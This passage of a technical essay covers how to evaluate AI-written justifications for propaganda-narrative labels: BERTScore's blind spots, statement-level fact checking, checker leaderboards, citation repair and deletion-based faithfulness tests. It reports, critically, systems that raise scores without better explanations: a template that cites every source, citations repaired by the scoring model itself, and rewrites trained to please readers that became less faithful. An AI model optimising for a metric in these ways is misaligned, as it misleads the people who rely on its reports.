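|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| halls | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| cancel | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Russians | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |

Precision is the average of the last column, 3.15/4 = 0.788. Recall is the average of the last row, 2.65/3 = 0.883, and F1 is 0.833. The word "halls" lowers precision because nothing in the reference resembles it, although "Killing Russian Culture" reports that a concert hall cancelled performances. Replacing "halls" with "theatres", which the article never mentions, would probably barely change the score.

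Scores can in principle run from −1 to 1, but even unrelated texts score well above 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling them:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences in the same language. Rescaling leaves the ranking of systems unchanged but makes the differences easier to read.

### The SemEval leaderboard

Piskorski and colleagues computed BERTScore with a version of BERT that covers all five languages, and ranked teams by average F1.

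| Language | Best team | Best score | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | KyuHyunChoi | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Hindi | PATeam | 0.755 | 0.670 |
| Portuguese | WordWiz | 0.749 | 0.680 |
| Russian | PATeam | 0.706 | 0.644 |
| Bulgarian | PATeam | 0.704 | 0.634 |

Outside English, the best scores ranged from 0.704 to 0.755 and the baselines from 0.634 to 0.680. Unrelated texts can score differently in different languages, so the higher score for Hindi does not show that its explanations were better than the Bulgarian ones.

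Rescaling makes the English scores much lower. If b is roughly 0.659, the value Guimarães and colleagues found for random stretches of English articles, the winner's score becomes 0.27 and the baseline's 0.02.

The winning system's explanations were also about as similar to the reference explanations as two annotators' explanations of an English article on the war were to each other (0.749). The measure can therefore hardly distinguish good systems from better ones. The top four English teams' scores on 68 test articles were within 0.008 of each other, and the leaderboard gives no margins of error.

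Four teams scored exactly 0 in English. Even irrelevant text would have scored far higher, so these teams probably submitted no usable English explanations. The other 13 teams beat the baseline.

### The case for BERTScore

BERTScore is fast and needs little computing power. Zhang and colleagues processed 192.5 pairs of sentences per second on one graphics card, so scoring all 326 of SemEval's test explanations should take seconds. The same texts and language model give the same score each time, whereas human raters may change their minds. BERTScore also works in many languages, and BERT's vectors were available for 104 by 2019.

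Good evidence shows that BERTScore can rank systems. In a test on machine translation into English from seven languages, systems' average BERTScores correlated with human ratings at 0.988 or higher for six of the languages, but at only 0.499 for Turkish. BERTScore was much less reliable for individual translations. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, ranged from 0.264 to 0.550. BLEU did worse for all seven languages, with values from 0.145 to 0.415.

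For image captions, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with one human measure of caption quality, but the correlation was only 0.322 for F1 and slightly negative for precision. Including what people had mentioned evidently mattered more than leaving out everything else. Writers of label explanations, like caption writers, have to choose what to include. Translators have much less choice, so the strong results for translation may not carry over to explanations.

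BERTScore also detects gross departures from the expected content. Kmainasi and colleagues compared the explanations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a baseline of reference explanations paired at random:

| Explanations | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| References paired at random | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Model without examples | 0.381 | 0.657 |
| Model with five examples in the prompt | 0.626 | 0.672 |
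| Fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.718 |

The Arabic score of 0.381 is low because the model answered in English every time. With examples in the prompt, it answered in English for only 2% of the texts. A developer could tell from a score so far below the random baseline that something was wrong. The baseline also helps in interpreting the English score of 0.657, which is only about 0.03 better than chance.

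Kmainasi and colleagues used different language models to compute the scores for the two languages, so the columns are not comparable. For the same reason, they warn against comparing their scores with those of Hasanain and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model reached 0.751 on the original English test set.

### Errors that barely change the score

Suppose the reference for "Killing Russian Culture" were "The author presents Russians as victims of hostility from the West". This table shows three illustrative justifications:

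| Justification | Words shared with the reference | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The author presents the West as victims of hostility from Russians. | All of them | No, it reverses who did what |
| The author presents Russians as victims of hostility from the West, including a ban on ballets. | All but the last five | Not the ban |
| In the article, Carnegie Hall's cancellation of a pianist's performances belongs to a wave of Russophobia. | "the" and "of" | Yes |

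If each word had a single fixed vector, the reversed justification would score a perfect 1. BERT's vectors depend on context, so the real score would be lower, but every word would still have a very close match. The invented ban would lower precision somewhat but not recall. The third justification is the only one that the article fully supports. It would get partial credit for words such as "Russophobia", which is close to "hostility", but it would probably score lowest because its writer chose different evidence than the annotator did.

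Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness on pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with different meanings, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore reached 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions and 0.685 on pairs with swapped words, so it got nearly a third of the harder comparisons wrong. Seven older measures did worse on these, at 0.527 to 0.650.

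The difficulty lies partly in the vectors. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", "the author saved the lawyer" and "the author was saved by the lawyer". People's similarity ratings reflected who had saved whom. In BERT and three other models, similarity depended on whether two sentences had the same grammatical structure, not on whether the lawyer and the author had swapped roles. Some components of the models did track the roles, but this information had only a weak effect on the overall representation. This evidence is indirect, because Denning and colleagues compared whole sentences, while BERTScore matches tokens.

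Negation causes a similar problem. *ProBel* and SemEval explanations often depend on a "not", as when an article denies that a policy works. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which are likely to get a high similarity score despite their opposite meanings.

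Small factual errors also have little effect on BERTScore. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o put an error into each sentence of some reference summaries by replacing specific words, and the summaries' scores hardly fell.

The opposite problem is that a correct text can score low because it uses different words. BERTScore was meant to solve this but does so only in part. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) describes a test in which each measure scored two sentences against an original. One paraphrased the original in mostly new words, and the other kept most of the words but changed the meaning. On one of the datasets, the measures clearly favored the sentence with the wrong meaning.

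### Evidence from medicine and question answering

Two larger tests come from other fields. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave language models the abstracts of medical studies and had them write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of such studies. The references were the real conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. In one condition, the researchers first negated the factual claims in the abstracts, and the models accepted the negated claims and wrote coherent but false conclusions.

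Ha and colleagues used BERTScore to compare each conclusion with a reference. They also had three language models rate each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the same reference, using a written rubric.

| Model | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
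| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For Gemini, the conclusions from negated abstracts scored only 0.010 lower, about one standard error. In five of the seven rows, they scored slightly higher than those from true abstracts. The effect may be weaker for news, because medical conclusions use a lot of stock phrasing. Even so, a measure that cannot distinguish a conclusion from its opposite is a poor test of whether a justification is faithful to its article.

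The judges' ratings fell sharply, so a judge can expose false conclusions by comparing their claims with those of a reference. The ratings also correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of people with medical or biological training. That check covered 20 conclusions in each of four conditions, none of which used negated abstracts.

The false conclusions contradicted the references, but they followed from the abstracts the models had received. Someone checking the conclusions against those abstracts could not have found fault with them.

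*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well BERTScore separates correct from incorrect answers to short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct. BERTScore reached 0.769 for Llama's answers and 0.730 for Mistral's, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE, an older measure based on shared sequences of words, did better, at 0.878 and 0.825.

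BERTScore therefore gives some indication of correctness, but not enough to decide whether a particular answer is right. The test was limited by its use of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as the standard. Three people checked 200 of the answers, but the researchers used those human labels to assess only ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini. The reference answers were also mostly short, so differences in length could affect the score more than they would when comparing two explanations of similar length.

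### Improving the comparison

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that measures based on BERT are vulnerable to factual errors partly because they model similarity. They propose measures based on entailment, which test whether one text must be true if the other is. These were much more robust, and combining them with existing measures made the latter 15% to 30% more robust.

Entailment would catch the reversed justification in the example above, because the reference does not imply that Russians are hostile to the West. It would not help the justification about Carnegie Hall, because the reference does not imply that Carnegie Hall cancelled anything. That detail would count as unsupported even though it is in the article.

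Using several references would reduce this problem. For image captions, Zhang and colleagues compared each caption with about five written by people and kept the highest score. SemEval's organisers could have kept both annotators' drafts as references where the two agreed on the label. A justification based on either annotator's evidence could then score well, though one based on a third, equally good passage would still score lower.

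### What bbStar's experiment measured

For bbStar, Tyagi and colleagues wanted justifications to be factually accurate as well as similar to a human explanation. They write that they added the table of label definitions "to enhance factual accuracy and reduce hallucinations", and they used retrieval to ground justifications in the article. In their conclusion, they describe the resulting justifications as factually aligned.

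The experiment compared the justifications with the references by BERTScore and did not count hallucinations. The full system scored higher, so its justifications were closer to what the annotators had written. They may also have contained fewer invented details, since an invented detail usually has no close match in the reference and lowers precision a little. But the score would also rise if GPT-4o had written more briefly or chosen the same themes as the annotators, even with just as many invented details.

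The small gain from the definitions is even harder to interpret. The references tend to restate the label, so a model that borrows wording from the label's definition may match them more closely without using any more of the article. Testing whether either addition reduced hallucinations would require splitting the justifications from all three versions of the system into separate statements and counting how many the article does not support.

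## Checking each statement against the article

Counting unsupported statements takes longer than computing a BERTScore, but it tests a justification against the article and needs no reference explanation. Even the best models need this check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard for summaries of supplied documents. In October 2026, the leaderboard listed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

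### The procedure

1. Split the justification into statements that can each be true or false on their own.
2. For each statement, collect every passage in the article that supports it, even partly.
3. Decide whether those passages together entail the statement.
4. If they do, decide whether the passages that the justification cites are enough by themselves.
5. Put the justification aside and decide whether the cited passages meet the label's definition.

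Steps 2 to 4 follow a method that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies to reports by AI research systems. For each sentence in a report, a language model copies out the supporting passages, and a program confirms that the copies are exact. The model then tests whether the passages entail the sentence. On 50 sentences, the method's verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 between the method and the annotators and 0.71 between two annotators.

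Splitting a sentence into separate statements can introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) checks that each statement still follows from the sentence it came from. For example, "Most restaurants are closed on Sundays" must not become "Restaurants are closed on Sundays", and "could potentially fix the bug" must keep its "could". In a justification of "Killing Russian Culture", the words most at risk of being dropped are "the author implies that", and losing them would turn a statement about the article into one about Carnegie Hall's motives.

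Models also extract different numbers of statements from the same text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 statements per article and Gemma 27B extracted 14.0. One unsupported statement lowers the share of supported statements by about 7 percentage points if there are 14 statements and by 4.5 if there are 22. A comparison of two systems should therefore use the same model and prompt to split both systems' justifications into statements.

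Step 5 needs a separate decision because a statement can pass every earlier step and still be poor evidence for the label, as with the phrase "special operation". Hiding the justification during this step helps, because a fluent argument may make a weak passage look relevant.

### Support and coverage

Two shares summarise the results for one justification:

support = supported statements / all statements

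coverage = annotated evidence passages used / all annotated evidence passages

Support is an older and more common measure than coverage, which requires passages that people have marked. *GSAR* (2026) describes how RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from documents, splits an answer into statements and has a language model decide which ones the documents support.

In this illustrative case, annotators marked four passages of "Killing Russian Culture": the headline, the sentence about a wave of Russophobia, the sentence about Gergiev and Matsuev, and the sentence about dead artists. A system's justification contains these four statements:

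| Statement | Supporting passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes that Russians in the West have faced a wave of Russophobia. | Wave of Russophobia | Yes |
| Carnegie Hall cancelled performances by Denis Matsuev. | Gergiev and Matsuev | Yes |
| The Munich Philharmonic broke with Valery Gergiev. | Gergiev and Matsuev | Yes |
| It did so because Gergiev refused to condemn the invasion. | None | No |

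Support is 3/4 = 0.75. The justification uses two of the four marked passages, so coverage is 2/4 = 0.50. Their harmonic mean is:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60

F1, which combines support and coverage, can be higher for a justification that contains an invented reason than for one that doesn't. If the system deletes the invented reason, support rises to 1.00 and F1 to 0.67. If it keeps the invented reason and adds a correct statement about the dead artists, support is 0.80, coverage is 0.75 and F1 is 0.77. It is therefore better to report support and coverage separately.

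It is also easy to score well on support alone. The statement "The article presents Russia as the victim of a Russophobic West" has a support of 1.00, although it only restates the label. Its coverage is 0 because it doesn't use any particular passage.

Systems can also raise coverage without explaining anything. In CheckThat! 2026, the competition that Truong and Tian entered, teams had to generate full fact-checking articles from a claim, its verdict and a set of source documents. Coverage was the share of those documents that the article cited. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, used a template that takes a sentence from every source and puts "According to" and the website's name in front of it, with no prose written by a language model. The system cited 99.6% of the sources and came second of 11 teams. The team also tried three times to have a model write all or part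 of the article, and each version scored lower.

For narrative labels, coverage should count only passages that annotators chose, and count a claim once if the article repeats it.

### How automatic checkers work

The simplest automatic checker is an entailment classifier, a fairly small language model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a justification, a developer uses the article as the premise and one statement from it as the hypothesis. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) recounts that researchers first tried this on summaries in 2019 and found that classifiers trained on standard entailment data transferred poorly. Researchers later adapted the classifiers to whole documents, and then had large language models write training examples closer to the errors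 models make.

A language-model judge is a general model prompted with the article, the statement and a question. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness in a way that works well as that question. A claim c is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". A claim that the document neither confirms nor contradicts fails, even if it is true.

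Judges are less dependable when they choose between two texts. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a study of models that explain another system's output, one leading model judging pairs of texts preferred the first text 83% of the time and never declared a tie. Asking the judge about a single statement avoids this bias.

FaithLens, released in December 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict on a claim and explains it. Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, explanations and verdicts for existing examples. They discarded those with wrong verdicts or unhelpful explanations, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict. Because the second reward depends on an explanation's effect on another model, it is closer to a test of plausibility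 than of faithfulness to the checker's own decision.

The 12 test sets include news summaries, summaries of dialogues and meetings, answers to questions, and claims that require combining several facts. Eleven come from the LLM-AggreFact collection. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100. The news column covers summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

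| Checker | News summaries | Average of 12 sets | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 84.9 | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 86.8 | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier specialised checker | 70.0 | 80.7 | – |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 on average at less than a hundredth of the cost, but both larger models did better on news. Si and colleagues also tried splitting the claims into single facts before checking them, which changed the average by no more than 0.5 points for any of the ten checkers. Splitting a justification is still worthwhile because it shows which part failed.

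### The strongest checkers of 2026

LLM-AggreFact's public leaderboard uses the original data and a different score, balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The figures below, from November 2026, are therefore not comparable with those for FaithLens.

| Checker | Average of 11 sets | News summaries |
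|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 |

All but the first are decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines two decision models with a general frontier model. It uses the frontier model unless both decision models label the claim as supported with high confidence, and it counts a contradiction only when two models give that label.

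GauntletScore's advantage on news came partly from reading summaries one sentence at a time. It was right on 15 news summaries that one of its decision models got wrong. Eight of these were correct except for a single detail, which GauntletScore caught and the model missed. Typical errors were swapped sides, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer the article never names. However, the news set has only 57 unsupported summaries, and GauntletScore caught 33 of them. The frontier model alone, asked once about each claim in a sample, scored 79.6 overall compared with GauntletScore's 80.0, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer with access to a strong general model may not need the rest of the system.

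Two checkers with similar accuracy can make very different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.3 for Jev and 73.8 for Astra, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%. For justifications that readers will trust, the share of unsupported statements a checker accepts matters more than its balanced accuracy. Astra was also far more expensive, at $8.93 per thousand claims compared with about five cents for Jev.

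A checker's errors also distort the support figure. Suppose a system writes 1,000 statements, of which the articles support 900. This illustrative table applies GauntletScore's published error rates to them:

| Error rates used | Supported statements accepted | Unsupported statements accepted | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 855 of 900 | 42 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Average of 11 sets | 737 of 900 | 23 of 100 | 0.76 |

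With the news rates, measured support is almost exactly right, but only because the two kinds of error cancel out, and 42 unsupported statements still reach the reader. With the average rates, the checker catches more unsupported statements, but about two-thirds of the 240 statements it rejects are supported. Before relying on a checker, developers should have people label a few hundred statements from their own articles and calculate how often it makes each kind of error.

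### Reported speech, irony and implied claims

News articles contain many statements that the writer does not assert. "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her" does not establish that Bob was looking for her. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in early experiments, models were only about 65% accurate at recognising whether a text asserts a statement embedded in this way. The researchers then stopped counting such a statement as true on its own. Newer models may do better, but a checker should at least see who is speaking, as when "Killing Russian Culture" quotes Jorit Agoch.

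Overlap measures are little help in checking statements against an article. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), BERTScore and an older measure penalised paraphrases of a debate more than summaries that left out a speaker or named the wrong one. Comparing the summary with each speaker's words separately corrected this. A news checker can likewise test statements attributed to Agoch only against Agoch's quotes.

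Statements that attribute a claim to the article's author cause a more technical difficulty. An article rarely contains the words "the author writes", so a weak checker may reject a correct statement that begins with those words. Galat and Rizoiu saw something similar when they added a reviewer's name to each citation. The source texts did not mention the reviewer, and the small model that scored the citations rejected more of them. A developer can avoid the problem by adding "The author of this article writes:" before the premise.

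A literal check cannot detect irony. For example, if an author wrote "How generous of Carnegie Hall to let us keep Tchaikovsky", the sentence would appear to support the statement that the author praises Carnegie Hall. The surrounding paragraph usually makes the tone clear, so the checker needs more than the single sentence, and a person should review passages that mock or exaggerate.

Implied claims are harder because strict entailment excludes much of what readers reasonably infer. De Santis and colleagues had two models draw inferences from 30 short texts and showed the results to 280 people. People agreed with most of the inferences but kept adding others the models had missed. The models were more cautious than people on texts about social situations and less cautious on shorter, more factual texts. A story about blame and prejudice is closer to the social texts, so a model may reject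 an implication that most readers would accept.

The participants labelled each inference as factual, deducible or wrong. Similar labels would suit the statements in a justification, which could be marked as stated, implied or unsupported. "Russophobia led Carnegie Hall to cancel" would count as implied, and the justification would have to present it that way.

Some statements, such as "The text portrays Russians as victims", summarise a whole article and can be entailed only by several sentences together. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of how to trace summaries to their sources, allowed up to three supporting sentences for each summary sentence. This made the attributions more accurate but sometimes added weaker sentences. For a narrative label, the checker can test the specific statements first. If none of them passes, the summary statement is unsupported. Otherwise, the checker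 can decide whether the passages behind the specific statements are enough, taken together, to support the summary statement.

### Whole texts and single statements

Most of the human labels used to test checkers apply to a whole summary. By the usual rule, a summary should be labelled unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule. Five language models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries, giving 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. The study then compared each summary's human label with the minimum and the mean of its sentence scores. If one sentence out of three is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

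Human labels correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. In the largest collection, which has 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's mean correlated with human labels at 0.47 and its minimum at 0.39. Annotators evidently tend to accept a summary when most of it is right.

False alarms by the models could also explain this result, since a single one changes the minimum much more than the mean. To test this, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand, and every model's error rate was low enough to rule this explanation out. An annotator also reviewed summaries that were originally labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unsupported.

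This affects the scores of the checkers described above. In one of the four collections, which contains the multi-sentence texts from LLM-AggreFact other than the CNN summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the texts that people had labelled faithful. For the CNN summaries, the figure was 2%. A checker that rejects a text for one real error loses points whenever the annotators let that error pass, so the leaderboard may favour lenient checkers.

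Annotators should therefore check one statement at a time against the article, and a program should combine their answers. An annotator who judged the Gergiev justification as a whole might well approve it, because three of its four statements are correct. If annotators judge each statement separately, the justification fails, and anyone reading the record can see that the invented reason caused the failure.

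Reviewing verdicts again also helps. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts audited verdicts and the reasons given for them, and revised the labels where necessary. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after three additional rounds, and they were better at auditing than at labelling claims once. As with labels, annotators should record their own judgments before they see a checker's.

### Repairing or withholding a justification

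When a statement fails the check, the first step is to find out whether the statement itself is wrong or only its citation. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 conclusions in logic problems that did not follow from the premises cited for them. Of these, 191 (83%) did follow from the problem's full set of premises. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in one AI research system, where most errors in the final report came from the agent that assembles it. About 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. News articles may differ from both cases, but searching the rest of the article before deleting the statement takes little effort.

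| Result of the check | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another passage supports the statement | Replace the citation | A statement about Matsuev cites the sentence on unnamed singers and directors; cite the one that names him |
| The passage supports a weaker statement | Rewrite | "Carnegie Hall has banned Matsuev" becomes "Carnegie Hall cancelled performances by Matsuev" |
| No passage supports any version of the statement | Delete | Gergiev's refusal to condemn the invasion |
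| The remaining passages do not meet the definition | Withhold the justification and have a person review the label | Only the cancelled concerts remain, with no cause |

Deleting a statement can remove the only evidence for one part of the label's definition, so the test of fit has to come after the repairs. Withholding the justification is useful in itself, because an analyst who receives a label without one knows to look at the article.

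SourceMinds, a system that Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, describe, makes repairs of this kind in fact-checking articles. If a draft has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources or an important uncited sentence, a language model checks every sentence. It can rewrite an unsupported sentence, replace its citation or remove it. An automatic auditor then works through the article:

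1. It removes citations to documents that were not among the sources.
2. For each factual sentence without a citation, it finds the three most similar passages and attaches one only if an entailment classifier gives it a probability above 0.5.
3. Where a sentence has several citations, it removes any that add almost nothing to the entailment score.

None of these steps checks whether a sentence's only citation supports it. If the cited source is real but does not support the sentence, and the draft was cited well enough to skip the earlier review, the error remains.

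| Measure | SourceMinds | Competition baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall: the cited sources together support the sentence | 0.339 | 0.240 |
| Citation precision: they do, and each of them is necessary | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Coverage of the source documents | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Entailment between the article and a professional's version | 0.245 | 0.298 |

The citations are better than the baseline's, but about two-thirds of the cited sentences still fail. Hasan and colleagues did not test the system without the auditor, so the improvement may come from the writing prompt, which requires a citation for every factual sentence. The lower entailment score is consistent with their observation that the articles cite relevant facts without fully connecting them to the verdict.

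Galat and Rizoiu repaired citations with the same small model that the competition used for scoring. If the model rejected a sentence, their program tried the next one in the source. This replaced at least one cited sentence in 60% of the articles, and citation scores for those articles rose from near zero to near one. Some of the new sentences may well be better evidence, but the scores cannot show this because the same model chose the sentences. Developers should evaluate repairs with a different checker or human reviewers.

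Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, include withholding in their procedure. They rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers, and a model called the fidelity auditor compares each version with the evidence. It has three possible outcomes:

- pass;
- fail, with the faulty words quoted and instructions for repairing them;
- a request to review the sources, when essential evidence is missing or contradictory.

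A failed explanation is revised up to twice. If any of the four versions written for a claim still fails, the researchers drop the claim from their data.

Wen and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on explanations that had passed. A majority of three other models judged 95.8% of its rewrites faithful, up from 74.0% before training. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.1% without such training. The gain is large, but the training also taught the model what readers prefer, and Wen and colleagues do not separately report how many faulty explanations the two rounds of revision fixed.

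Training sometimes made the rewrites more appealing to simulated readers but less faithful. In one variant, these readers preferred the rewrite to the original 91.4% of the time, up from 82.7% at the previous stage, while the share of faithful rewrites fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. A system that revises its justifications to please readers therefore needs a fidelity check after the last revision.

Withholding justifications also changes what the scores mean. In an illustrative test on 100 articles, one system withholds 40 justifications and has a support of 0.98 on the remaining 60, while another withholds none and has a support of 0.90. The first may be no better at writing justifications, because it may have skipped the difficult articles. Developers should report the share withheld beside the support figure, and compare the two systems on the 60 articles that both explained.

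## Testing whether the cited passages drove the label

A justification can pass every check against the article and still cite passages that had no effect on the label. To test for an effect, a developer has to change the classifier's input and see what happens to the label. Most tests do this by deleting text.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two deletion tests that researchers still use in 2026. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Both tests use p, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text:

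comprehensiveness = p(full article) − p(article without the cited passages)

sufficiency = p(full article) − p(cited passages alone)

If the classifier relied on the cited passages, removing them should lower the label's probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. The passages alone should give nearly the same probability as the full article, so sufficiency, which measures the drop between the two, should be low. A negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident without the passages, which is hard to explain if it had relied on them.

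In this illustrative example, two classifiers each give "Killing Russian Culture" the label "The West is Russophobic" with probability 0.90. The justification is the same for both and cites the two sentences that mention Russophobia.

| What the classifier relies on | Full article | Without the passages | Passages alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences on Russophobia | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
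| The name "Gergiev" | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Deleting the cited sentences cuts the label's probability by more than half for the classifier that relies on them, and using only those sentences as input restores most of it. For the other classifier, deleting them barely changes the probability, and using them alone gives a low one, because the name it relies on is in neither sentence.

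A probability of 0.30 may still look like weak support, but some classifiers favour a label even when they have nothing to read. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives a normalised version of sufficiency that allows for this:

S = 1 − max(0, p(full article) − p(cited passages alone))

normalised sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

S₀ is the value of S for an empty text, and higher scores are now better. If both classifiers give the label a probability of 0.30 for an empty text, S₀ is 0.40. The classifier that relies on the sentences then scores 0.83. The one that relies on the name scores 0, so the cited passages gave its label no support.

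The two tests can also disagree. Suppose one justification has a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.15, and another has 0.40 and 0.50. The second is better by comprehensiveness and worse by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible and argues that neither test is wrong. A list of passages can mean that the label depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the evaluator has to decide which claim to test. "The article received this label because of these sentences" most naturally means that the label depends on the sentences, so comprehensiveness fits it better. Sufficiency matters more if analysts will read the passages instead of the article.

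### Comparing with random passages

Deleting almost any text can lower a classifier's confidence, so a drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much deleting other text would lower it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore included a random baseline when they compared LIME, gradients and attention weights as ways of finding the words a classifier relies on. LIME makes many small changes to a text and fits a simple model to the classifier's resulting outputs. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Attention weights are numbers the classifier computes when it combines information from different words. The scores below are averages over deleting, or keeping only, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. FEVER is a dataset of claims to check against source texts.

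| How the words were chosen | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| At random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, attention did no better than chance. On film reviews, attention matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but deleting the words LIME chose had a larger effect on the model's output. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that even the passages people mark do not necessarily score well on these tests, so a passage can fit the label without having driven it.

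When the test removes whole sentences, the control should remove about as much text. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that review their own answers about images, shuffles the sentences that contain no evidence and removes them one by one until it has removed as many tokens as the evidence contained. Sun also matches the number of words.

"Killing Russian Culture" has seven passages, counting the headline. If a justification cites two of them, the other five form only ten pairs, so a developer can test them all. The cited pair would have the largest effect by luck 1 time in 11, so a single short article is weak evidence, and the developer needs to average over many articles.

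*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by its random baseline, so a ratio above 1 is better than chance. By that method, LIME's comprehensiveness on FEVER would be 6.2 and attention's 1.1. These ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to 0, so reporting both the score and the baseline is safer.

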